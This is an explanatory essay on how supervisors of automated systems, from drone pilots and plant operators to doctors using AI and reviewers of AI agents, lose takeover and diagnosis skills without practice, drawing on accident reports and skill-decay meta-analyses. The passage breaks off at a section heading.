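# How supervisors of automated systems lose proficiency when other duties take their training time

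## What supervisors of automated systems must be able to do

In supervisory control, a machine performs a task while a person, the supervisor, sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when something goes wrong. Drone crews, control-room staff in power stations, airline pilots using autopilot and, more recently, people who oversee AI systems all work this way. Supervisors may go for long stretches without doing anything difficult, but the role exists because automation sometimes fails, and they must then notice the failure, work out what has happened and take over. Doing that well takes practice. When their daily work offers little of it, they have to get it from training, which competes for time with their other duties.

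The term comes from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army primer on air defence, traces his idea to the problem of steering a distant spacecraft. Signals take minutes or hours to arrive, so people on the ground cannot control the craft from moment to moment. Sheridan proposed dividing control between them and the computers on board. More generally, the supervisor gives instructions to a computer and receives information from it, and the computer runs the process through its own sensors and actuators.

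Supervisory control comes in degrees. At one step on Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation, the computer suggests an action and carries it out only if the person approves. At the next step, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, place supervisory control anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic operation, which covers most of the scale.

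### From monitoring to handing back

Sheridan gave the supervisor five functions: planning, teaching (instructing the computer), monitoring, intervening and learning from experience. A lack of practice hurts monitoring and intervening most, and these two divide into six tasks. For example, a drone crew might consist of a pilot and a sensor operator in a ground control station. They have entered a route and an altitude, and the aircraft keeps to both by itself for most of the flight.

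The crew's first task is to monitor the aircraft. The pilot must know what it ought to be doing and compare that with what it is doing. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can replace much of this watching, but someone must still notice when an alarm is broken. Keeping a log helps less than one would hope, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

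Next, the pilot has to detect a fault, which the automation may hide. An automatic controller counteracts disturbances, so a slow deterioration may not show in the readings until the controller can no longer compensate. If our drone's engine were weakening and the autopilot kept adding power to hold altitude, the flight would look normal for some time.

A pilot who notices something odd must then diagnose it. *Pilot Distracted by Checklist Caused MQ-9 Crash*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a misdiagnosis at the Nevada Test and Training Range on 7 June 2016. A crew had just received control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone, from the team that launched it. The aircraft began climbing to a preprogrammed altitude. Nothing was wrong with it, but the pilot took the climb for a malfunction and switched to the landing configuration, which also turns off the aircraft's stall protection.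 He was preoccupied with checklist procedures and failed to respond correctly to the stall warnings, and the aircraft crashed.

A supervisor must also be able to decide whether to intervene at all, which requires knowing when the machine is already handling the problem. Forces News reported on a British Watchkeeper drone that touched down too far along a runway in Wales. Its computer did not register the landing, so it aborted and climbed away under power as it neared the end of the runway. The pilot cut the engine at 12 metres, and the drone glided over a road and hit a tree 900 metres beyond the intended landing spot. Investigators concluded that the drone could have completed its automatic go-around, after which the crew could have commanded another approach. The pilot's decision is understandable, since there were only seconds to judge and a drone that climbs away unexpectedly looks out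 of control.

Taking over is the fifth task, and one accident shows how it can go wrong. On the night of 25 April 2006 a Predator B drone was patrolling the US border with Mexico when the pilot's console locked up. He moved control to a second console, which normally runs the camera. The checklist told him to match the second console's controls to the first before switching, but according to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, he said in an interview that he was in a hurry and did not do so. A lever on the second console was set to fuel cutoff, so switching consoles cut off the engine's fuel. The operating agency's procedures also called for a technician to act as co-pilot and help with the checklist, but this did not happen. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) gives the pilot's failure to use the checklist as the probable cause.

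The supervisor's last task is to hand control back to the automation. Before doing so, the supervisor should know that the fault is gone, or at least that the automation can cope with it, and that the machine has the right goal and settings. *Brave New World Still Human* (2007) recounts that the Predator pilot did not understand why the aircraft kept descending when he cut its link to the ground to trigger its automatic emergency response. He was handing control back without a diagnosis, and the aircraft crashed.

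Supervising software involves the same tasks. Suppose a developer reviews the actions of an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out a job in many steps, such as editing files and running commands on a server. The agent needs her approval for each risky command. For hours its requests are sensible and she approves them. Then, while clearing out old test data at her request, the agent proposes a command that would delete live customer records. She has to notice that this request differs from the previous fifty, find out why the agent confused the two sets of data, refuse the command, perhaps finish the job by hand, and restart the agent with better instructions. Noticing and diagnosing the error are harder than refusing the command, which takes one click.

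Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this kind of work real-time oversight: a person stops, changes or overrides individual outputs of an AI system before they do harm. They say that to intervene, the person must understand enough to recognise when action is needed and have enough control to carry it out. They also rank three things oversight can achieve, from easiest to hardest: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and relying on it exactly when it deserves reliance. The Watchkeeper pilot did not achieve the last of these. The paper presents a framework by specialists from several disciplines and does not measure how often reviewers succeed, but under that framework AI reviewers and drone pilots do much the same job.

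People who supervise automated systems seem to think that understanding the system matters most. Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 soldiers who operate, teach or evaluate the US Army's Patriot missile-defence system and asked them to rank eight problems by how badly each could harm a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works came first, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8. Accepting the system's recommendations uncritically scored 3.0, although the air-defence warrant officers, who specialise in the system, worried about it more than the others did. These are opinions from a small group, and people may well underrate a bias they share. The researchers' own list of key skills is broader: crew coordination, decision-making, interpretation, situational awareness, system operation and vigilance.

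### Why taking over needs more skill than average

Bainbridge's paper is the classic statement of the difficulty. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar process industries, with some examples from the flight deck.

A designer who regards people as unreliable automates as much as possible, leaving people an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, these tasks are monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill to stabilise the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault.

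Manual skill fades without use, especially the sense of when to act and how strongly. When an experienced plant operator changes a setting, the process moves smoothly to its new level after a few adjustments, whereas under an inexperienced operator it swings back and forth around the target. An operator who was once experienced but has spent a long time monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced one. When the readings swing, such an operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or their own last correction was poorly judged, and fixing their own errors adds to the workload.

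A supervisor's cognitive skill suffers in two ways. First, people retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they seldom use it. They develop this knowledge only by acting on it and seeing the results, so classroom instruction is not enough without practical exercises. Second, the supervisor lacks an up-to-date mental picture of the process. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must act at once has no time to do this and works from minimal information.

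A supervisor has to take over when something is wrong, so the usual actions may not be the right ones. Bainbridge concluded that whoever takes over should have more skill than the average operator and a lighter workload. But automation has removed the daily work that used to build that skill. The most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person to take over, may therefore need the greatest investment in training that person, which she called perhaps the final irony.

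She also worried that skills would be lost from one generation of operators to the next. The first people to monitor an automated plant had often run it by hand, and the plant could rely on their old skills for years, but their successors would not have those skills.

The argument rests on reasoning and selected studies, and it does not establish how large the loss is in any given job. Bainbridge herself pointed out most of its other limits. If a process can shut down cheaply and simply, it should do so automatically, and nobody needs to take over. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must also be automatic because no person can react in time. Where alarms are frequent, supervisors get plenty of practice from handling them. The argument applies most strongly to systems that rarely fail, cannot simply stop, and leave a person just enough time to act, such as Bainbridge's example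 of an aircraft in flight. An AI agent can often stop, which makes its reviewer's position easier unless stopping partway through a job would itself do damage.

The two American crashes suggest that good written procedures cannot entirely replace the missing skill. The Predator pilot skipped a checklist that would have kept his engine running. The Reaper pilot was absorbed in checklist procedures for a malfunction that did not exist. A checklist helps someone who has diagnosed the problem correctly and has the discipline to use it. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

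### Training before and after qualification

Supervisors need training to get any practice that their job does not provide. *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, lists the three kinds of individual training that the American armed services must give their drone pilots.

Initial qualification training teaches the basics of flying and then how to fly a particular drone. At the time of the audit, the Army gave an 8-week common course followed by 12 to 25 weeks on one type of aircraft. Air Force drone specialists spent five months on the basics, including 39 hours in a small manned aircraft, and then four months learning their drone.

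Mission qualification training starts when a pilot arrives at an operational unit and ends when the unit declares the pilot fit for its missions. The pilot can already fly the aircraft and now learns what the unit uses it for.

Continuation training is all the training a pilot receives after qualifying, for as long as they stay in the job. It is meant to maintain and improve their skills, and it includes refresher training, which restores skills that have faded or are about to. For our drone pilot, a simulated engine failure six months after qualifying would count.

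Continuation training matters most to Bainbridge's argument, since the first two kinds end about when the long quiet stretches of monitoring begin. It may also be the easiest to interrupt. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Guidance Memorandum to AFMAN 11-202 Volume 1, Aircrew Training* (2024) requires crew members doing initial qualification in their own unit to put training ahead of other duties. Students on contractor-run courses, including refresher courses, are to be free of unrelated duties. The manual's chapter on continuation training sets minimum requirements and penalties for missing them, but has no similar general rule to protect training time.

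### Proficient, current and ready

Proficiency, currency and readiness all describe how prepared a supervisor is, and people easily confuse them. Proficiency is how well a person can perform a task now. Under the Air Force manual, crew members are proficient when they can do the task at the minimum acceptable level of speed, accuracy and safety. Currency is how recently or often the person has done the task. Readiness is an official grade of how prepared a person or unit is for its job.

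A pilot can be current without being proficient. Suppose our drone pilot must practise an engine failure in the simulator every 90 days, and last did so ten weeks ago. She got through it, but she had just read the procedure and the instructor had told her which failure was coming. Her record shows only the date of the session, so she counts as current. Tonight the engine fails without warning, four hours into a quiet flight. She misreads the first symptoms, does two steps in the wrong order and loses the aircraft. Her commander could not have known from the record that she wasn't proficient. Conversely, a veteran back from four months' leave may have lapsed on paper and still fly the drill perfectly.

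The manual's definition allows for the first case. It says currency requirements should keep the *average* crew member at a minimum level of proficiency, so someone who learns slowly or forgets quickly may still fall below that level. A crew member whose currency has lapsed for up to six months must demonstrate proficiency to an instructor or another designated person to regain it, but staying current requires no such demonstration. Periodic evaluations test every crew member, but a skill can fade between them.

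An Air Force crew member is "mission ready" after completing initial and mission qualification training, and while maintaining qualification and proficiency in the unit's mission. Although the definition includes proficiency, the visible reason for losing the status is missing required continuation training. The US Army gives drone pilots one of three readiness levels according to the training they have completed. It grades whole units separately in unit status reports, which cover equipment and staffing as well as training. Some information about a pilot's actual skill is lost in the pilot's readiness level, and more is lost in the unit's grade.

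### How a failure at takeover builds up

Supervisors of a reliable system get little practice on the job at diagnosing faults and taking over. Continuation training should make up for this, but other work displaces it, as GAO found among American drone crews, and the supervisors' skills decay. Records show dates and completed events more readily than performance, so the decay goes unrecorded and leaders see no reason to act. When the automation fails, the supervisor who has to take over can no longer do it well enough.

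Each link is an empirical claim, and the last is probably the hardest to establish because accidents rarely have one cause. AIN's *UA accident investigation yields safety recommendations* (2007) reported that, after the Predator crash, the safety board voiced concern about the pilot's lack of proficiency in emergency procedures. It also reported that an official asked why the control console had been allowed to lock up so many times without anyone fixing it. Either a better-practised pilot or a working console might have saved the aircraft.

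## How fast unused skills decay

Skill decay is the loss of trained skills or knowledge after a period without use. The retention interval is the time between the last practice and the next test or use. If a drone pilot practises handling an engine failure in March and faces a real one in September, her retention interval is six months. A leader who cancels the pilot's training in June ought to know roughly how much worse the pilot will be at handling an engine failure by September.

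Corey Tatel and Phillip Ackerman's *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is the largest attempt to measure how fast unused skills decay. This meta-analysis pools 1,344 results from 457 reports in which researchers trained people in a skill, gave them little or no practice for a time, and tested them again. On average, performance fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month when researchers measured accuracy, and by 0.06 when they measured speed or a mixture of the two. People had lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures.

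### Measuring a loss of skill

Some studies count errors, some count seconds and some award points on a checklist. To combine them, a meta-analyst converts each result into an effect size, which here is

effect size = (average score at the later test − average score at the end of training) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. Suppose a class of new drone pilots flies a simulated engine failure, and an instructor marks each pilot out of 100. They average 80 with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of them score between 70 and 90. After six months without practice, they average 73. The effect size is (73 − 80) ÷ 10, or −0.7, and the minus sign shows a loss.

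If the scores had been closer together, with a standard deviation of 5, the same seven-point loss would have given an effect size of −1.4. An effect size therefore describes a loss relative to how much trainees differ from each other. It can't show whether anyone has become unsafe, because that depends on how far above the safe minimum they started.

### Three, six and twelve months without practice

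It is tempting to multiply the monthly rate by the number of months, which for accuracy gives a loss of 0.48 after half a year. That is too low. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, his doctoral dissertation, sets out the fitted model for a nearly identical set of 1,352 results. It is a straight line that does not start from zero:

- accuracy: loss = 0.25 + 0.08 × months
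- speed: loss = 0.14 + 0.06 × months
- mixed: loss = 0.58 + 0.06 × months

The first line shows a loss of a quarter of a standard deviation at the moment training ends, which cannot be literally true. Some of the loss probably comes quickly, in the first days or weeks, and a straight line can only show this as an immediate drop. Some of it may also be the difference between the last of many practice attempts in a row and an attempt made without warming up.

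The next table gives the losses Tatel calculated from these lines before rounding. Each percentage is the share of the original training gain that remains.

| Time without practice | Accuracy | Speed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.48 (68% left) | 0.33 (83% left) | 0.77 (69% left) |
| 6 months | 0.72 (52% left) | 0.52 (72% left) | 0.96 (61% left) |
| 12 months | 1.18 (20% left) | 0.90 (52% left) | 1.33 (46% left) |

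Suppose our pilot is due to practise engine failures every three months and the instructor's marks measure accuracy. She finished training with the class average of 80. If she keeps to the schedule, she will have slipped to about 75 by each session. If other duties make her miss one session, she will go six months without practice and slip to about 73. If she misses three in a row, she will go a year without practice and slip to about 68. Training typically raised accuracy by 1.49 standard deviations, so a comparable beginner would score about 65, and our pilot would have lost most of what she gained from training after a year.

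If scores are normally distributed, a pilot who scored in the middle of her class on the last day would perform at the 32nd percentile of that day's scores after three months, the 24th after six months, and the 12th after a year.

These figures are averages, and those for long gaps are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Of the 493 retention intervals in Tatel's main dataset, 44% were shorter than a week and only 29 were longer than six months. He also left out two intervals, of five and ten years, because they would have distorted the line. The line cannot continue indefinitely, because it predicts that by about 16 months people will have lost all the accuracy they gained, and that they will then become worse than beginners. Tatel tried curves, but they fitted no better for speed and mixed measures. For accuracy they fitted better but implied that skill would at some point recover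 without practice, so he kept the straight line.

Another weakness of the estimates of how much training gain remains is that the gains varied a good deal between accuracy, speed and mixed measures, probably because the tasks differed too. Most of the mixed results, for instance, came from medicine and dentistry, where beginners may start from a lower level than on a simple laboratory task. Tatel advises treating these estimates cautiously.

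The main limitation in applying the table to a particular job is that the studies differ so much. The length of the gap accounts for about 14% of the variation between accuracy results and 5% of the variation between speed results. After allowing for it, the true losses in accuracy still have a standard deviation of about 0.65. At six months, roughly two-thirds of skills should therefore show a loss between 0.1 and 1.4. In our pilot's class, that is a loss of between one and fourteen points. The table is good evidence that unused skills usually decay and that the loss after several months is often large, but it is a poor guide to how much skill any one supervisor has lost.

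### What the older review found

Before 2025 the standard reference was *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), which pooled 189 data points from 53 articles. It found a loss of 0.01 immediately after training and 1.4 after more than a year. These losses are broadly in line with the newer figures, although the older review had even less data on long gaps. About half of its data points covered gaps of a week or less, and 88% of them came from laboratories.

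Arthur and colleagues looked at both physical and cognitive skills. They counted a task as physical if it required things like strength, endurance and coordination, and as cognitive if it involved perception, mental operations, problem solving and decision making. The average loss was 1.15 for cognitive tasks and 0.75 for physical ones. When researchers measured accuracy, the average loss was 1.02, compared with 0.33 when they measured speed.

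They had expected the second result. Trainees often reach near-perfect accuracy early, and an instructor may then conclude that they have mastered the task when they still have much to learn. The newer analysis gives weaker support for a difference. Accuracy declined at 0.08 a month and speed at 0.06, but the confidence intervals (the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data) overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

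The two reviews disagree about the first few days. In the 1998 data, people tested between one and seven days after training had lost 1.01 standard deviations, about as much as people tested after six to twelve months. To find out why, Tatel repeated the older review's method on studies from the same period, keeping only skills that involve bodily movement. The loss of accuracy fell to 0.13 standard deviations within a week but was 1.12 at six to twelve months. He suspects that the older review's early losses came largely from artificial tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables. People seem to keep physical skills fairly well for a week or two and then lose them over months, whereas they may lose some kinds of memorised material almost at once.

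### What changes the rate

Many earlier reviewers considered overlearning the most important influence on skill retention. Overlearning means continuing to practise after reaching the required standard, as when our pilot handles the engine failure correctly and then does it ten more times. The extra practice may make the response more automatic, so that it takes less concentration, and it gives people confidence that reduces stress at the test. Arthur and colleagues cite Schendel and Hagman's finding that people who overlearned how to take apart and reassemble a machine gun lost less of the skill, and a 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues that found a moderate benefit overall.

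Their own data showed little effect, but 87% of the studies did not report enough to work out how much overlearning had taken place. Tatel suggests the effect is also hard to find because most people finish training well before their performance becomes automatic. If so, there has been little real overlearning to study. So the benefit is probably real, but these reviews don't show how many extra practice engine failures our pilot would need to retain the skill for another three months.

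Proficiency fell *less* per month on tasks with many distinct steps than on tasks with few, but Tatel's fitted models also show a larger initial drop for tasks with many steps. With mixed measures, the loss after three months works out at about 1.0 for tasks with many steps and 0.5 for tasks with few. The two are level at around seven months, and after a year the loss is greater for tasks with few steps.

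This may be due to the type of task rather than the number of steps, because real-world tasks tend to have more steps than laboratory tasks, and people retain real-world skills better anyway.

The loss of accuracy grew by 0.16 standard deviations a month on laboratory tasks, but by only about 0.05 on real-world tasks. If skill at the engine-failure drill decays like skill at other real-world tasks, our pilot's loss after a year is closer to 0.9 standard deviations than 1.18.

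The results for military and transport tasks, which most resemble work in a drone unit, are contradictory. Accuracy drops by about 0.2 at first and then stops declining, while speed declines by about 0.14 a month, which is faster than average. The accuracy figure is based on 66 results and the speed figure on 22, and Tatel concludes that the evidence is insufficient to distinguish one kind of real-world task from another. Neither figure is therefore a good reason to reassure or alarm a drone unit.

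Occasional practice during the gap appears to help. People who had some chance to perform the skill lost accuracy more slowly than others, by 0.06 standard deviations a month, but showed no clear benefit in speed. These chances were often slight, such as optional access to a simulator for medical students or an earlier test in the same study. Tatel infers that testing employees now and then may itself slow the decay. However, the comparison is between different studies rather than between people randomly assigned to practise or not, so other differences between the studies could explain some of the benefit.

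People surely differ in how fast they forget, but these reviews contain little about it. Tatel checked whether the age or type of participants affected the rate and found nothing informative. He had only group averages, so he could not have seen differences between individuals in the same group. The same loss also matters more to some people than to others. Someone at the 90th percentile who loses a full standard deviation drops to about the 61st percentile of the original class, whereas someone at the 50th drops to about the 16th. This is a problem for any currency requirement that, like the Air Force's, is set for the average crew member.

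### How far the figures apply to supervisors

Tatel's dissertation, *Procedural skill retention and decay*, covers only skills with a motor component, meaning the person must do something with their body other than speak. Tatel excluded tests in which people recite the steps of a procedure or answer multiple-choice questions. Flying, guiding a missile, inserting a breathing tube and moving the controls after an engine failure all count.

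Much of what a supervisor does falls outside this definition. Our pilot must notice that the engine is losing power, work out why, and decide whether to intervene before she touches the controls. For the developer who reviews an AI agent's commands, the only physical action is a click. The military tasks in the dissertation overlap slightly with this kind of work, since they include diagnosing faults in a tank turret. But the figures apply much better to taking over than to diagnosis.

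The 1998 review found a larger loss for cognitive tasks than for physical ones, which suggests that diagnosis and judgement would decay faster. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in a 2013 meta-analysis of training relevant to organisations. Tatel quotes an average loss of 0.35 for mainly cognitive tasks and an improvement of 0.23 for mainly physical ones.

This may not apply to supervisors, partly because the cognitive tasks in the older data included memorising nonsense syllables, which has little in common with working out why an aircraft is descending. A pilot understands how an engine, its fuel and its altitude are connected, and connected material is easier to retain. Arthur and colleagues expected people to retain natural tasks better than artificial ones for that reason, though the difference they found was tiny.

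Some researchers have argued that people should retain cognitive skills better than physical ones because they can practise them in their heads. Arthur and colleagues (1998) excluded studies in which people rehearsed during the gap, and predicted faster cognitive loss on the assumption that nobody was rehearsing. A pilot on a quiet night shift could spend ten minutes asking herself what she would do if the engine quit, but she may not. The 1998 figures probably overstate her loss if she does this regularly, and may be closer to the truth if she doesn't.

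These studies also generally followed people from initial training, whereas a supervisor may have years of practice, which should slow the decay. But flying the drone every day may make her feel that she is using her skills, even if she has not handled an engine failure for a year. Research on airline pilots, whose hand-flying and thinking skills have fared differently under automation, is a more direct test of how supervisors' skills decay than either meta-analysis.

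No one has yet measured how quickly working supervisors lose their skill at diagnosis. Indirect evidence suggests that this skill is unlikely to decay much more slowly than the physical response and could well decay faster, but it doesn't justify a monthly rate.

### Why retention tests understate the loss

People relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it, as some of the earliest researchers showed by testing themselves. Tatel describes how Edgar Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for more than two years, and then retrained over 11 days. Another researcher learned to type over five months and tested how quickly he could regain the skill after 25 years, and again after 50, when he was over 80. These researchers usually could not match their old performance at the first attempt, but they regained it in less time than they had taken to learn the skill.

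Fast relearning makes refresher training easier, but it also makes decay hard to measure. Suppose our pilot scored 90 at the end of training and returns after six months for a test of five simulated engine failures. She scores 50, 70, 85, 90 and 90. Her average of 77 is 13 points below her earlier score, but her first attempt, the only one she would get in a real emergency, is 40 points below it.

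Tatel tried to avoid this by using the first attempt at each retention test wherever a study reported it, but many studies reported only an average of several attempts. Even a first attempt can understate the decay if the task is continuous. A pilot hand-flying a drone makes hundreds of small corrections and may regain much of her skill within the first few minutes of the test.

In 378 of the 1,352 results, people appeared to perform better after the gap than at the end of training. Most of these followed gaps of a week or less, when the later test may have served as more training, but 122 followed longer gaps. Lack of practice is unlikely to have improved the performance of so many groups. Relearning during the test or unreported practice during the gap could explain these results.

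A third explanation is that people trade speed for accuracy. A pilot who suspects she is rusty may take twice as long over an engine-failure drill to avoid mistakes. A researcher who measures only accuracy will conclude that she has lost no skill. Of the 122 odd results, 16 came from studies that did find a loss on the other measure. For a supervisor with only seconds to act, a slow correct response may be no better than a wrong one.

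In *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024), Ackerman and Tatel examined problems in measuring skill decay. They trained 150 people on four tasks, two of which simulated air traffic control, and retested them after a month. Different ways of measuring and analysing the results led to biased conclusions about decay, especially when people were relearning during the retest. This warning is relevant here because air traffic control is closer to a supervisor's work than golf or juggling, although a month is short compared with the gap left by a cancelled training programme.

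Accuracy declined faster over time in published studies than in theses, technical reports and other unpublished work, so the published record may exaggerate the monthly rate of decay. Tatel doubts that this affected his results much, and thinks that on balance they are more likely to understate decay than overstate it. In principle, testers can easily correct for relearning by giving a first-look test, before any warm-up or refresher, and scoring the first attempt separately.

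## Which skills routine supervision leaves unpractised

A supervisor's daily work maintains only the skills it uses. A drone pilot who flies four nights a week regularly practises entering routes, reading displays and talking to her crew, but not handling an engine failure. Some drone crews don't even practise all of their ordinary missions. Airline pilots are a good group for studying the effects of this lack of practice, because they fly often but leave much of the work to automation.

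### Airline pilots without their automation

In 2014 a team led by a research psychologist at NASA's Ames Research Center published an experiment with 16 volunteer pilots who flew Boeing 747-400s for U.S. airlines. They averaged 17,844 flying hours, including 623 in the previous year, so they were in regular practice at their jobs. Each spent about five hours in a simulator with various parts of the automation switched off. Another 747 pilot sat in the second seat and followed the volunteer's instructions but, unlike a real colleague, did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

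The researchers first tested hand-flying by having each pilot fly an arrival with the automation on, then by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which way to steer), and then by hand with only the basic instruments. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and flight director off, yet the group did fairly well. Pilots missed their assigned altitude by more than 300 feet in 1 of 48 cases with the automation on, and in 5 of 48 in each of the hand-flown conditions. Speed errors rose from 4 in 48 with the automation on to 11 with the flight director and 7 without it. None of these differences was statistically significant, though with so few pilots the test could easily have missed a moderate loss of skill. Pilots had the clearest trouble during an aborted landing, a hectic phase of flight, when they strayed from their assigned speed in 12 of 32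 cases in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other.

The pilots did much worse when they had to work out for themselves where the aircraft was. A 747's flight computer normally follows a route the crew enters in advance. The researchers had the pilots navigate without the computer, using radio beacons, which all of them had learned to do but none still practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, and 15 flew to it without difficulty. But seven then misjudged by at least two nautical miles where to begin an aborted landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a serious error. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment, but they lost track of their position and of what came next.

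The last part of the experiment most resembles an emergency that a supervisor might face. The researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then introduced three faults.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
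| One heading indicator was wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

Almost all the pilots noticed each fault, but many did not compare the suspect instrument with a working one a few feet away. When the airspeed readings failed, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning but only five added power, and eight set off the warning at least four times. Pilots who said they practised handling puzzling readings in their airline's recurrent training did no better than the rest. The researchers suspected that this practice covered a few familiar failures and did not carry over to others.

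An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about, except during the instrument failures. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the automation was flying, compared with 7% when they flew by hand on basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed indication failed (0.76). Mind-wandering was not similarly correlated with hand-flying errors.

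The researchers think pilots practise their cognitive skills by following what the automation is doing, and lose the habit when they let it run. This is plausible, but a pilot who daydreams in the simulator may make more mistakes that day without having lost any skill. The experiment shows that these pilots' cognitive skills were weak, but it leaves some doubt about how much they had declined, because it had no earlier scores and no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by hand. A 1971 experiment makes a decline more likely. Its pilots trained to proficiency and then did not fly for four months. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but their cognitive skills deteriorated significantly.

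### Emergencies that process operators seldom meet

Operators of chemical plants and power stations regularly practise watching readings and correcting small deviations, but they get little practice at depressurising a unit, purging and draining valves, or preparing a plant for a storm. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022), a review of 58 studies, describes what can go wrong when they have to do these rarer tasks.

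In one case, workers at a sulfuric acid alkylation plant closed only one valve while isolating two vessels for an infrequent maintenance job. The control system showed signs of a leak, but nobody recognised the leak. Flammable liquid collected and caught fire, and an operator suffered second-degree burns. In another case, staff at a chemical plant prepared for Hurricane Harvey but underestimated it. The site had flooded badly before, but none of the experienced operators could remember how severe those floods had been. Staff could not keep a flammable material cool enough to stop it decomposing, and the resulting fire endangered people up to a mile and a half away.

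The operators in the first case may have forgotten how to isolate the vessels, or may never have learned to do it properly. The second case looks more like a loss of experience across a whole workforce than the decay of any one person's skill. In a simpler case, a chemical-plant operator quoted in the review said that supervisors planned the rota so that everyone did everything regularly, but people were sometimes away for a long time and lost knowledge.

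The review gives stronger evidence that rare tasks are a problem than it does about the size of the problem in control rooms. Only 28% of its studies concerned process industries, and 41% were laboratory experiments. The average gap between training and testing was about 17 weeks, whereas an operator may face a system failure years after learning how to handle it.

### Doctors who use AI to find polyps

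In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctor still steers the camera and makes the decisions, but AI systems can now do part of the detection by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined whether doctors who had become used to AI assistance were worse without it. They used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. In the three months before AI was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed with the AI off. The difference of 6 percentage points (95%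 confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This observational study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The patients may have differed in ways the records did not capture. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which would be expected if those rates had been high partly by luck.

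Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Either their own performance had fallen so far that the AI could not make up for it, or something else in the second period made adenomas harder to find or less common. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists changes over time, differences in the mix of patients and seasonal variation as possible explanations. The Polish study was the only direct evidence of doctors losing skills that the review found.

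Even if the fall was real, it probably wasn't the skill decay that follows a cancelled training programme. The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and were still doing hundreds of colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on such a system become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they used AI. A doctor who has started to wait for the machine's marker may miss a polyp that she could still recognise.

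A larger Norwegian trial did not find a lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Less experienced doctors did so in 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the two periods without AI once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Between those periods, six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed the same.

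The trials may not contradict each other. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any loss may be temporary. The Norwegian results also don't rule out a modest loss. For experienced doctors, they are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. The less experienced doctors were also gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden some harm from the AI. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not fall after AI was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, treats the result as reassuring.

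The Polish team called its study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials. It was replying to letters from other doctors, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. So far, one observational result is worrying and two are more reassuring, but none settles the matter.

### Skills that people never acquire

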